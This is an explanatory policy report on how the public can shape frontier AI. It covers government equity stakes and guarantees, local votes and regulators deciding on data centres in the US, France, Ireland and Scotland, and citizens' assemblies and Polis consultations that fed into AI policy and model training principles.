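A public shareholding, meaning a stake owned by the state or a public fund, could provide some rights inside the companies that train frontier models. A public computing centre gives researchers their own machines but no such rights. How much say a shareholding gives depends on its terms, because a government can own a large stake and still have no vote.

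### What a share carries

An ordinary share usually comes with a vote and a claim on dividends, the profits a company pays out. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a sale of the company, but they don't normally decide what it makes. A government holding ordinary shares would have to persuade or replace the directors to stop a training run. Large investors often negotiate for a board seat, or for information rights that let them see plans and accounts other shareholders can't. A special share, or "golden share", lets its holder veto decisions listed in the company's constitution.

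Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each and pays a yearly dividend of $2 per share. A state that owns 100 million non-voting shares, or 10%, receives $200 million a year. If a foreign buyer offers $150 a share and the other owners accept, the state gets $15 billion but can't stop the sale. Now suppose the state instead has one special share, which pays nothing, and the company's constitution requires the state's consent to any sale. The state could then block a sale even if every other owner voted for it. It would have no say over how the company trains its models unless the constitution also required its consent for that.

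The United States has had a golden share in US Steel since 2025, when President Trump made it a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. The share carries a veto over some company decisions, including closing plants and moving jobs abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. The veto works, but Trump holds it while he is president, and Congress has no part in using it.

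AI companies have similar arrangements. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the directors, though it owned only about 26% of the company. A government with a few per cent of OpenAI's ordinary shares would therefore have little influence over the board.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay the chipmaker Intel $8.9 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company. The money came from awards Intel already had under earlier programmes, so Congress did not vote on the deal. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the main terms:

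- The Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions that mainly protect the deal itself and Intel's relationship with the government.
- It cannot sell any shares for a year.
- If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips, within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each.

The government's stake gives it no board seat and no information rights (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, nearly five times what the government had agreed to pay.

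The right to buy more shares is the part of the agreement that comes closest to giving the government control. At the price implied by that $42 billion, about $97 a share, the government would pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $23.3 billion. The other shareholders would bear the cost through dilution, so the right makes selling the factories expensive but does not forbid it.

The Intel deal is the largest of about 30 such deals, worth $26.7 billion in total. Roytburg found no official list of them, and only one of the four agencies involved has clear statutory authority to own shares. Federal budget documents record the purchase of Intel's shares but not their rise in value. Congress provided much better oversight in 2008, when it created a special inspector general and an oversight panel for the bank rescue.

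### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026 to invest in domestic companies. It offers start-ups £1–10 million on market terms and up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers. In November the fund joined a funding round that valued Fractile, a chip designer, at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund put in £10 million, the top of its usual range, it would own less than 0.2% of Fractile.

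EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* reports that the fund does not disclose the amounts of individual investments, so MPs and other outsiders can't judge whether the state paid a sensible price. An independent committee makes nearly all the investment decisions on behalf of a government-owned company, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. This protects the decisions from ministers who favour particular companies. The fund's chair, James Wise, is still a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, as TechRound notes. That job presumably helps him know the market well, but it could also create conflicts of interest.

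The fund may help some British companies grow, but it isn't meant to influence OpenAI or Anthropic. The computing time it provides may matter more to a young company than its cash.

### The American proposals of 2026

Three plans would give the American public shares in the leading developers themselves.

| Proposal | Size of stake | Votes | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading company | Not announced | Early talks in July 2026 |
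| President Trump | Voluntary; size not announced | Not announced | No public details as of July |
| Senator Sanders | 50% of each large AI company | Yes, with board seats | In the Senate; lapses in January |

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. Fortune reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also privately pitched a government stake to officials. The fund could work like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), 5% of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress. If the fund paid out 5% of that sum each year, every American would get about $6. Stakes in the other companies would raise the figure, but the payments would make people rich only if the companies'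 value rose enormously.

Trump told reporters in June that government stakes would be almost "a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). His treasury secretary wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children, while his commerce secretary preferred to put them in a sovereign wealth fund (Mueller, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, 2026).

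Bernie Sanders introduced a far more radical bill on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax of half the shares of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. These include companies that run AI data centres, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Amazon, for example, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest of the company, which seems far too short.

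Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and separate seats would go to people representing labour, privacy, AI safety and other interests. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own.

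The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But young AI companies pay few dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares, and the votes attached to them, to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

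The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may also challenge the compulsory transfer in court. According to The Financial Express, two law professors have suggested a smaller tax, payable in shares, that would not give the government a controlling stake. This tax would probably meet less resistance, but it would also give the public less say.

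### Guarantees: losses without ownership

A loan guarantee exposes the public to a company's losses but usually gives it no share of the profits. Suppose a treasury guarantees a $10 billion loan for a data centre, and lenders cut the interest rate from 9% to 5% because they no longer fear a default. The company saves $400 million a year. The treasury gets at most a fee if the company prospers, but loses $6 billion if the company fails and the site sells for $4 billion.

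In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and had discussed them only for chip factories.

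However, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had written to the White House asking it to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit doesn't expose the treasury to a default, so Altman's denial was consistent with the letter. But the public would have paid a large part of the cost without receiving any shares. The argument took place almost entirely in interviews and social media posts, and nothing Sacks wrote would bind a later administration.

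### Can a government regulate what it owns?

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government with 2% of a $3 trillion company has a $60 billion interest in its success. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation, a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* adds that a stake could make a federal bailout more likely.

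The timing of OpenAI's offer makes this worry more serious. According to NBC Palm Springs, the White House had recently asked the company to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with a government that was deciding who could use its product. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

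The government already gains when AI companies do well because it taxes their profits, but it taxes their competitors too, while shares would tie it to particular companies. Sanders's commission would help by separating the shareholder from the regulator. His bill also bars the fund from bailing out AI companies. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and it would be under great pressure to do so if $7 trillion of public wealth depended on them.

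Control of the votes is a problem even if nobody wants a bailout. Trump holds the US Steel veto, and Intel's board effectively decides how the government votes most of its Intel shares. Sanders's commission would represent more interests than one president does, but its independence would depend partly on how easily a president could fire its members.

Public stakes also create a risk of political favours. According to Roytburg, ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's deal. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar by June, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Wilkins and Tucker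 (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". I expect few such dividends from a portfolio whose holdings citizens cannot look up.

### How Norway's parliament oversees its oil fund

Norway has a much better system for supervising public shares. Its oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, invests the state's petroleum income in thousands of foreign companies. Parliament passed the law that governs the fund and must vote on any withdrawal, which can go only to the state budget. The finance ministry sets the investment rules and reports to parliament every spring on the results and any changes it proposes. A committee examines the report before parliament debates it. The central bank manages the shares and publishes how it will vote at company meetings. Parliament appoints the council that supervises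 the bank.

All this makes the fund answerable to parliament, but the fund has limited power over the companies it invests in. It may own at most 10% of a company's voting shares and usually has far less. In November 2025, it voted its roughly 1% of Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than 75% of the votes.

The same month, parliament paused the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Parliament had the final say and used it to protect the fund's investments in large technology companies, so even good oversight does not remove the conflict of interest.

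An American AI fund would have a worse conflict, since it would own companies that its own government regulates. It would also depend on one industry, whereas Norway's fund spreads its risk. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues for similar reasons that the comparison with Norway and Alaska fits poorly. Congress could still copy Norway's reporting practices, including a public list of holdings, an annual debate and published votes. These would improve oversight of the government's existing portfolio even if it never buys a share in OpenAI.

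### Conditions instead of shares

A government that offers a developer a grant, land or a contract can require it in return to report incidents, admit inspectors or reserve compute for public use, without having to win a shareholders' vote. An Australian parliamentary committee proposed conditions of this kind for companies that train models in Australia.

| Form of support | If the company prospers | If it fails | What the public can control |
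|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Dividends and a rising share price | Loses what it paid | Nothing |
| One special share | Nothing | Nothing | Decisions the constitution lists |
| Loan guarantee | A fee, if agreed | Repays the lender | What the contract requires |
| Grant with conditions | A share of profits, if agreed | Usually loses the grant | What the agreement requires |

Conditions on public support bind only companies that want the support, and officials can waive them. Intel's earlier grant of $2.2 billion had clauses that let the government recover money or share in profits. Roytburg reports that the 2025 deal removed those clauses. The government's shares have probably earned the public far more than the clauses would have, but the government also released Intel from other promises Intel had made in return for the grant. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials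 to get its consent before waiving a condition.

Conditions usually give the public more influence over how a company trains its models than a small shareholding does. A legislature can ask for both. When Congress authorised up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it required concessions from the company's workers and lenders and put a federal board in charge of the guarantees. The government also received rights to buy Chrysler shares, and it sold those rights for $311 million in 1983 after the company recovered.

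## What happens when local people can refuse a data centre?

A developer that doesn't want a grant or guarantee still needs land, electricity and usually water. Local and regional bodies control access to much of this, and one refusal can stop a project. Some American towns now let voters make part of the decision. France and Ireland let the public comment but leave the decision to others.

### Who decides what

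| Decision | Wisconsin | Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | City, village or town board, sometimes with the county | County or city council; objectors can appeal to a national planning commission |
| Water | Local utility; the state permits large withdrawals | Uisce Éireann, the state water company |
| Grid connection | The electricity company; a state commission approves major lines and power plants | EirGrid or ESB Networks, under the energy regulator's rules |
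| Electricity prices | The same state commission | Suppliers set prices; the regulator sets network charges |
| Tax relief | City council and a board of local taxing bodies for property tax; state legislature for sales tax | National parliament; councils set the yearly rate on business property |

Residents can vote out the councillors who approve a site, but not the regulators who decide how much of its cost other customers pay. Wisconsin's governor appoints the state commission, and an Irish minister appoints the energy regulator. A large data centre may need new power lines and substations, and unless the regulator charges the data centre for them, everyone's bills go up, including those of people far from the site. The Irish Times' *Households ‘put on the hook’ for cost of data centre expansion* (2026) covers a report suggesting that Irish consumers already pay disproportionately more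 for electricity than large data centres do.

### Port Washington votes on tax relief

Port Washington is a small city on Lake Michigan. In 2025 its council agreed to annex 1,900 acres from the neighbouring town for a data-centre campus, hours after the town's board approved the deal. The mayor told the public broadcaster WPR that the campus would almost double the value of the city's taxable property, which could halve residents' property taxes. Vantage Data Centers is building the $15 billion campus, which Oracle and OpenAI will operate.

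The city supported it with a tax incremental district. Suppose farmland worth $1 million pays $15,000 a year in property tax, and a data centre raises its value to $1 billion. The tax bill rises to $15 million a year. Schools, the county and the city keep sharing the original $15,000, while the other $14,985,000 pays for the roads, pipes and other works the project needs. If those cost $175 million, repayment takes about 12 years, ignoring interest. The schools and other public bodies get the full benefit only after that.

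Port Washington's tax district will last 20 years and pay for $175 million of infrastructure, according to *Port Washington residents approve referendum requiring TID vetting* (Duran, 2026). Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026) puts the whole tax deal at $458 million. Either way, residents may have to wait many years for most of the tax cut the mayor described.

Great Lakes Neighbors United collected more than 1,000 signatures for a rule requiring the city to get majority approval from voters before it creates a tax district with a base value or project costs above $10 million. Voters approved the rule on April 7, 2026, by 2,710 to 1,371, according to unofficial results. Previously, the planning commission and the council made the decision, as WUWM explained before the vote.

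The rule is binding, but it came too late for the Vantage campus, which keeps its tax district. CBS 58's *Port Washington Tax Increment District referendum passes* reports that one organiser called the vote partly symbolic and hoped other communities would copy it. The rule covers only tax relief. A data-centre company that doesn't need a tax district still needs only the usual permits, while a housing developer who needs one has to win a citywide vote. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, a business group, sued to block the rule. A judge let the vote go ahead, with a further hearing set for April 16, according to Particle.news' *Port Washington Voters Approve First-in-the-Nation Curb on Data-Center Tax Incentives*.

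### Moratoria and the November votes

On May 19, 2026, Barnes County, North Dakota, imposed a six-month moratorium on AI data centres (Ground News, *Study*, 2026). A short moratorium mainly gives a county time to write its rules before a developer applies. It is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it helps only if the county writes those rules before the moratorium ends.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favour of data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

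The measures differed in legal force. Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes bans, limits on megawatts, votes on the zoning of a single site and advisory questions. A council can ignore the result of an advisory question, though doing so may lose its members votes at the next election. The towns are also not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents are already organised.

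Data centres were also an election issue in Texas. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a research group's projection that the state's sales tax exemption for them will cost $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a seat in the US Senate, wants to end the exemption, but only the state legislature can do that. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called on the outgoing governor to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. The legislature meets in January, so she will soon be able to ask for them herself.

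### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the latest national count, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in three months.

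Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. It tracks projects that face opposition and adds up the value of those that developers or officials then cancel or postpone, so its total includes projects that may still go ahead. Its earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked only about $37 billion.

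It can also be hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay, since projects stall for lack of power or financing. Some developers apply in several places but intend to build in only one, so a refusal may rule out a site the developer would not have used. But even a delay can be expensive for a developer, as the Carnegie estimates suggest.

### France: the public speaks and the developer decides

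France's constitution gives everyone a right to take part in public decisions that affect the environment. An independent commission, the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), protects this right by running debates or appointing neutral "guarantors" to supervise consultations. CNDP (2026) counts 120 public debates and 579 supervised consultations since 1997. The commission does not rule on whether a project should go ahead.

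Campus IA is a plan for about 12 data centres on 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris. It would draw 1,400 megawatts and cost €30–50 billion. Its owners are the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX, the AI developer Mistral, Nvidia, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. So the French state was an investor in a project that its own officials had to authorise.

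The company and the grid operator, RTE, asked the commission for guarantors in July 2025. Under the article of the environmental code that applied, the developer chose the format of the consultation. According to CNDP (2026), Google referred a data centre near Châteauroux to the commission under a different article, which lets the commission decide what kind of debate to hold.

The consultation at Fouju ran from October 13 to November 23, 2025. *Bilan de la concertation*, the report by its guarantors (Durand and Gillard, 2025), records 135 people at the opening meeting and 85 at the last. Participants discussed noise, farmland, electricity, and whether a project with large foreign shareholders could make France more independent. One complained that "we do not know who will use this AI". Others calculated that reduced electricity taxes and network charges could cost the state almost €195 million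 a year, though the guarantors noted that Campus IA had not asked for the discount on network charges.

Someone also asked what would happen if most of the comments were unfavourable. French law lets the developer decide whether to continue, provided it publishes a response, and Campus IA continued. Durand and Gillard said the consultation clarified how the company would use a training building and added detail to its technical studies. Surveyors' discovery of the corn bunting, a protected bird, on the site had a more visible effect, because it forced the developer to change the project's boundaries.

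In their next letter, CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026), the guarantors asked for a monitoring committee that would include residents and independent scientists. They also noted that the company would not release its environmental studies until the formal public inquiry, which opened six days later. By then Campus IA had held a contract for a fast-track grid connection for three months. The inquiry ended on May 30. The local authority's timeline, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), dates Mistral's agreement to become the first customer to June 1, so people had given their views before they knew who that customer would be.

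State officials issued the environmental permits on July 29 and the building permit on August 28. The timeline puts the start of construction in September, the month the developer had planned a year earlier. The public could only comment, but some elected politicians could have refused, because a group of local councils owned the land and did not have to sell it. Supporters of consultation can point out that none of this delayed the project, though critics can reply that the company had little reason to make concessions when the procedure never threatened its schedule.

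Some in government oppose even this procedure. Cdurable.info (2025) describes proposals to take large data centres, nuclear plants and other industrial projects out of the commission's remit, which would cut its caseload by about half.

### Ireland: a regulator controls the grid

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to connect new data centres only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said it did not want a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry says its criteria amounted to one in practice. The CRU, an appointed body, therefore restricted data centres more than most elected councils could.

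The regulator replaced this policy in December 2025. According to CRU, a new data centre must now:

- provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its maximum demand;
- meet at least 80% of its yearly demand from additional renewable projects in Ireland, with six years to get them running;
- pass an assessment of whether its part of the grid has room.

DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) notes that these criteria apply above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. A data centre that used 100 megawatts all year would consume 876 gigawatt-hours and have to support 701 gigawatt-hours of new renewable generation. A wind farm that produces 30% of its theoretical maximum would need a capacity of about 267 megawatts to supply that.

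The requirement for matching generation protects the electricity grid but can move the problem to the gas network. In September 2026 the regulator's analysis showed that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). That is more homes than Ireland has. The data centres would get cheaper gas if they accepted possible interruptions to their supply.

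The public could comment on the draft rules, but nobody voted on them. Three environmental groups have since gone to court, arguing that the rules let data centres rely on fossil fuels, as The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026) reported in November. In The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026), the regulator's lawyers reply that its main job is to keep the electricity supply secure. A court can annul the policy if it breaks the law, but it cannot decide how much of the country's electricity should go to data centres. The regulator says the state should make a long-term plan for that.

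### Scotland gathers evidence before it builds

Scotland has no hyperscale data centres, but developers have proposed more than 20, including a 300-megawatt site near Falkirk. In October 2026 two committees of the Scottish Parliament began gathering evidence, one on the environment and the other on energy and the economy. *Scottish Parliament committees to gather evidence on 'impacts' of hyperscale datacentres* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that anyone could send in views until November 15. Ministers had already announced compulsory environmental assessments for sites above 50 megawatts and promised planning guidance by Christmas.

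The climate committee wrote to ministers after six evidence sessions, before finishing its inquiry. According to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres*, the committee highlighted a lack of information about what some sites would be used for. Witnesses had also warned that the company applying for planning permission might not run the data centre. A council could therefore approve a site without knowing who will operate or use it.

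The committees can only advise. Councils decide most applications, and Scottish ministers can take over important ones. But the evidence should reach ministers before they publish the guidance, and before Scotland has its first hyperscale site. Holyrood's *Hyper-critical* (2026) describes a growing grassroots campaign against the idea that the data centres are already decided.

### Should a national government be able to overrule a town?

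Some governments have responded to local resistance by moving, or proposing to move, the decision to national government. Developers in England can now ask for ministers to decide instead of the local council. A French bill introduced in 2024 proposed to let the state treat large data centres as projects of major national interest and change local plans itself. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump's permitting order speeds up federal reviews but does not change local zoning.

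West Virginia went further in 2025, when its legislature barred counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state certifies. The host county receives only 30% of the property tax from such a site, while 50% goes towards cutting the state's income tax.

The case for overruling towns is that the benefits of computing power are spread widely while the noise, traffic and construction are local. People all over a country may gain a little from better medical research or a more secure supply of computing, but they cannot vote in Port Washington. If every community can refuse, a country may fail to build something that most of its citizens want. The same problem arises with prisons, power lines and wind farms.

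The case against taking the decision away from local people is that those harmed by a data centre lose their best means of bargaining. A developer who needs a town's consent has a reason to offer quieter cooling, pay for a substation or choose a better site. The national benefit can also be much less certain than the local harm, particularly if nobody has said what the data centre is for. Removing the local decision may not end the opposition either, since voters can express their anger in state elections, as they did in Texas.

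A national government has a reasonable case for overruling a refusal if it can show why the country needs that particular site and the town is properly compensated. West Virginia's law is harder to justify because it takes away the county's say over certified sites in advance, along with most of the money.

### Do refused data centres go elsewhere?

Some developers move elsewhere when local people object, though not always far. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. Three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, home of its Fairwater campus, approved plans for another 15 Microsoft data centres. Microsoft might have built those anyway, but the opposition in Caledonia did not end its expansion in the area.

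In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city limits, and switched to a design that does not need water for cooling. The council failed to stop the project but protected the city's water supply.

Relocation can also fail. An American company chose County Mayo, in the west of Ireland, because the grid around Dublin was too constrained. In September 2026 it lost its planning permission there on climate grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). A month later, in The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026), an industry lobbyist argued that grid delays were deterring developers from investing in Ireland. The lobbyist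 has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for companies that can build in several countries.

These cases are too few to show how often refused projects move elsewhere. Local opposition does not yet seem to have reduced total investment. The four biggest spenders on AI still expected to invest far more in 2026 than in 2025, even as opposition reached record levels, though they might have planned to invest even more without it.

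Local refusal therefore affects where companies build and what they offer in return, but has very little effect on frontier AI itself. If a town rejects a data centre because of its water use, the company can train the same model in another state. Refusals would matter more if they came from whole states or national electricity regulators, because companies would have fewer places to build. Even then, they would mainly limit new capacity. A halt to construction in Texas would not stop OpenAI from training models at Abilene, which has already reached its planned size.

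## Have citizens' assemblies and other public consultations shaped AI development?

Local votes on data centres mostly let people accept or refuse a site or a tax break. Some governments, companies and charities have instead asked groups of ordinary people to study AI and make recommendations. These consultations contributed to a law in Taiwan and added a principle to the training of one frontier model. They have not yet determined how much compute anyone builds or what a company trains on it.

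### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Most people decline the invitation, so organisers usually draw lots twice. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered a survey and 177 were willing to take part for four days. The organisers then drew 40 members, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so the group would roughly match the population in age, sex, education and politics.

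The second draw corrects some of the bias among volunteers. University graduates made up 49% of the 177 volunteers but 38% of the final group. The draw cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as having a strong opinion about AI, and only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered.

The members spent the first weekend questioning experts and politicians and sorting their concerns into eight themes. On the second weekend they chose five issues, drafted proposals in small groups, and voted on the wording together while someone edited the text on a large screen. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and long-term public money for AI research.

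### How Polis groups opinions

Polis, an open-source online tool, can gather the views of thousands of people. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. They cannot reply to each other, which makes quarrels unlikely.

The software treats the votes as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into groups. The groups come from the votes alone, so nobody has to state their party or age.

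Polis then looks for statements that every group supports, scoring each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, 87.5% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49. The actual formula also adjusts for statements with few votes. This method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it can favour statements too vague to divide anybody.

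Some organisers add quadratic voting, which RadicalxChange's *Beyond YIMBY vs NIMBY* describes as a way to force trade-offs. Each person has a limited number of credits, and casting *n* votes for one option uses *n*² credits. With 100 credits, someone can cast ten votes for one option or five votes for each of four options.

### Four degrees of influence

A sponsor can use any of these methods and still ignore the result, so it helps to grade each trial by what the decision-maker owes the participants:

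- **Informed:** they receive information.
- **Consulted:** someone collects their views but does not have to answer them.
- **Answered in writing:** the decision-maker has to publish a reply to their recommendations.
- **Binding:** the decision-maker has to carry out the result.

The scale measures obligation rather than effect. A consultation can change a law if ministers like what they hear.

### Belgium, Taiwan and OpenAI

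In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, its government brought together 60 residents chosen by lot. Over three weekends, they heard from experts, discussed what role AI should have in Europe, and wrote recommendations for politicians. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only how governments applied it and later AI policy.

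Taiwan's digital ministry held "alignment assemblies" with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. In 2023 the ministry used workshops and Polis to ask what people wanted from generative AI. For an online assembly in March 2024, it texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who replied. They discussed deepfake advertisements and other online deception in small video groups. Participants wanted platforms to verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses, and in July Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law imposing similar duties. The assembly probably helped, although scam advertisements were already unpopular enough to give ministers other reasons to act.

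In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting "democratic inputs" on how AI should behave. One team asked Americans how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft guidelines, which experts and members of the public revised. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final versions. The process took about two weeks, so public deliberation is not always as slow as critics say.

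OpenAI had not promised to adopt any team's rules. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people about its models' behaviour and changed some of its published rules, but it chose which changes to accept.

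### How public statements became training principles

Anthropic trains its models partly by a method called constitutional AI. A model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and Anthropic uses these choices as feedback in further training. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write and vote on principles in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis.

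The researchers turned these into training material in four steps:

1. They removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repeated or technically unworkable.
2. They kept those with strong support in both of the opinion groups that Polis found.
3. They merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions. A wish for balanced information, for example, became an instruction to choose the more balanced and objective answer.
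4. They trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own list, so that they could compare the two.

About half the ideas on the two lists overlapped. The public's list placed more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, including age, disability and religion.

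Anthropic did not replace its commercial model with the experimental one, but in March 2024 it said it had added a principle on disability from the experiment to the list for Claude 3. This is the clearest case of public input entering a frontier model's training, but it was a single principle and Anthropic picked it. The participants never voted on the reworded list. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and some outside experts.

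### Newer trials reach data centres

Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz, who both work on public participation, want assemblies to consider data centres before officials make the main decisions. In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (2026), they argue that a project can have every legal permit and still lack the consent of the people who live with it.

Snohomish County, in Washington state, held a civic assembly in spring 2026, but it covered how the county government should use AI rather than how AI is developed. The organisers sent 15,000 letters, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Twenty-nine residents were each paid $500 to deliberate over three weekends, and every recommendation needed 80% support. They passed 35, including one for a board with independent experts and residents to oversee the county's AI systems. KNKX's *Snohomish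 County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that a proposal not to replace whole departments with AI got 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 residents voted.

Several members also wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. One complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the official subject. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix. The council had agreed in advance to receive the report and respond, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Councillors said they would consider making the recommendations law.

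In Australia, four organisations asked residents of the Southern Highlands, in New South Wales, on what terms, if any, they would accept a data centre at Moss Vale. Local people had been campaigning against the data centre's gas-fired power plants, which could generate up to 703 megawatts in total. The organisers planned to use Polis, quadratic voting and group discussions to produce a "community counter offer", according to *Is there such thing as a ‘good’ data centre?* (Carless, 2026).

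In November, Derryn Heilbuth of BWD Strategic, one of the four organisations, announced in *An Australian first* (2026) that the community had set new terms for development. A week later, Ingrid Skirka objected in a letter, *A curated workshop does not speak for the Southern Highlands* (2026). The exchange shows the difficulty with a counter-offer that residents have not voted on. A developer may cite it as local consent, while opponents can say they never agreed to it.

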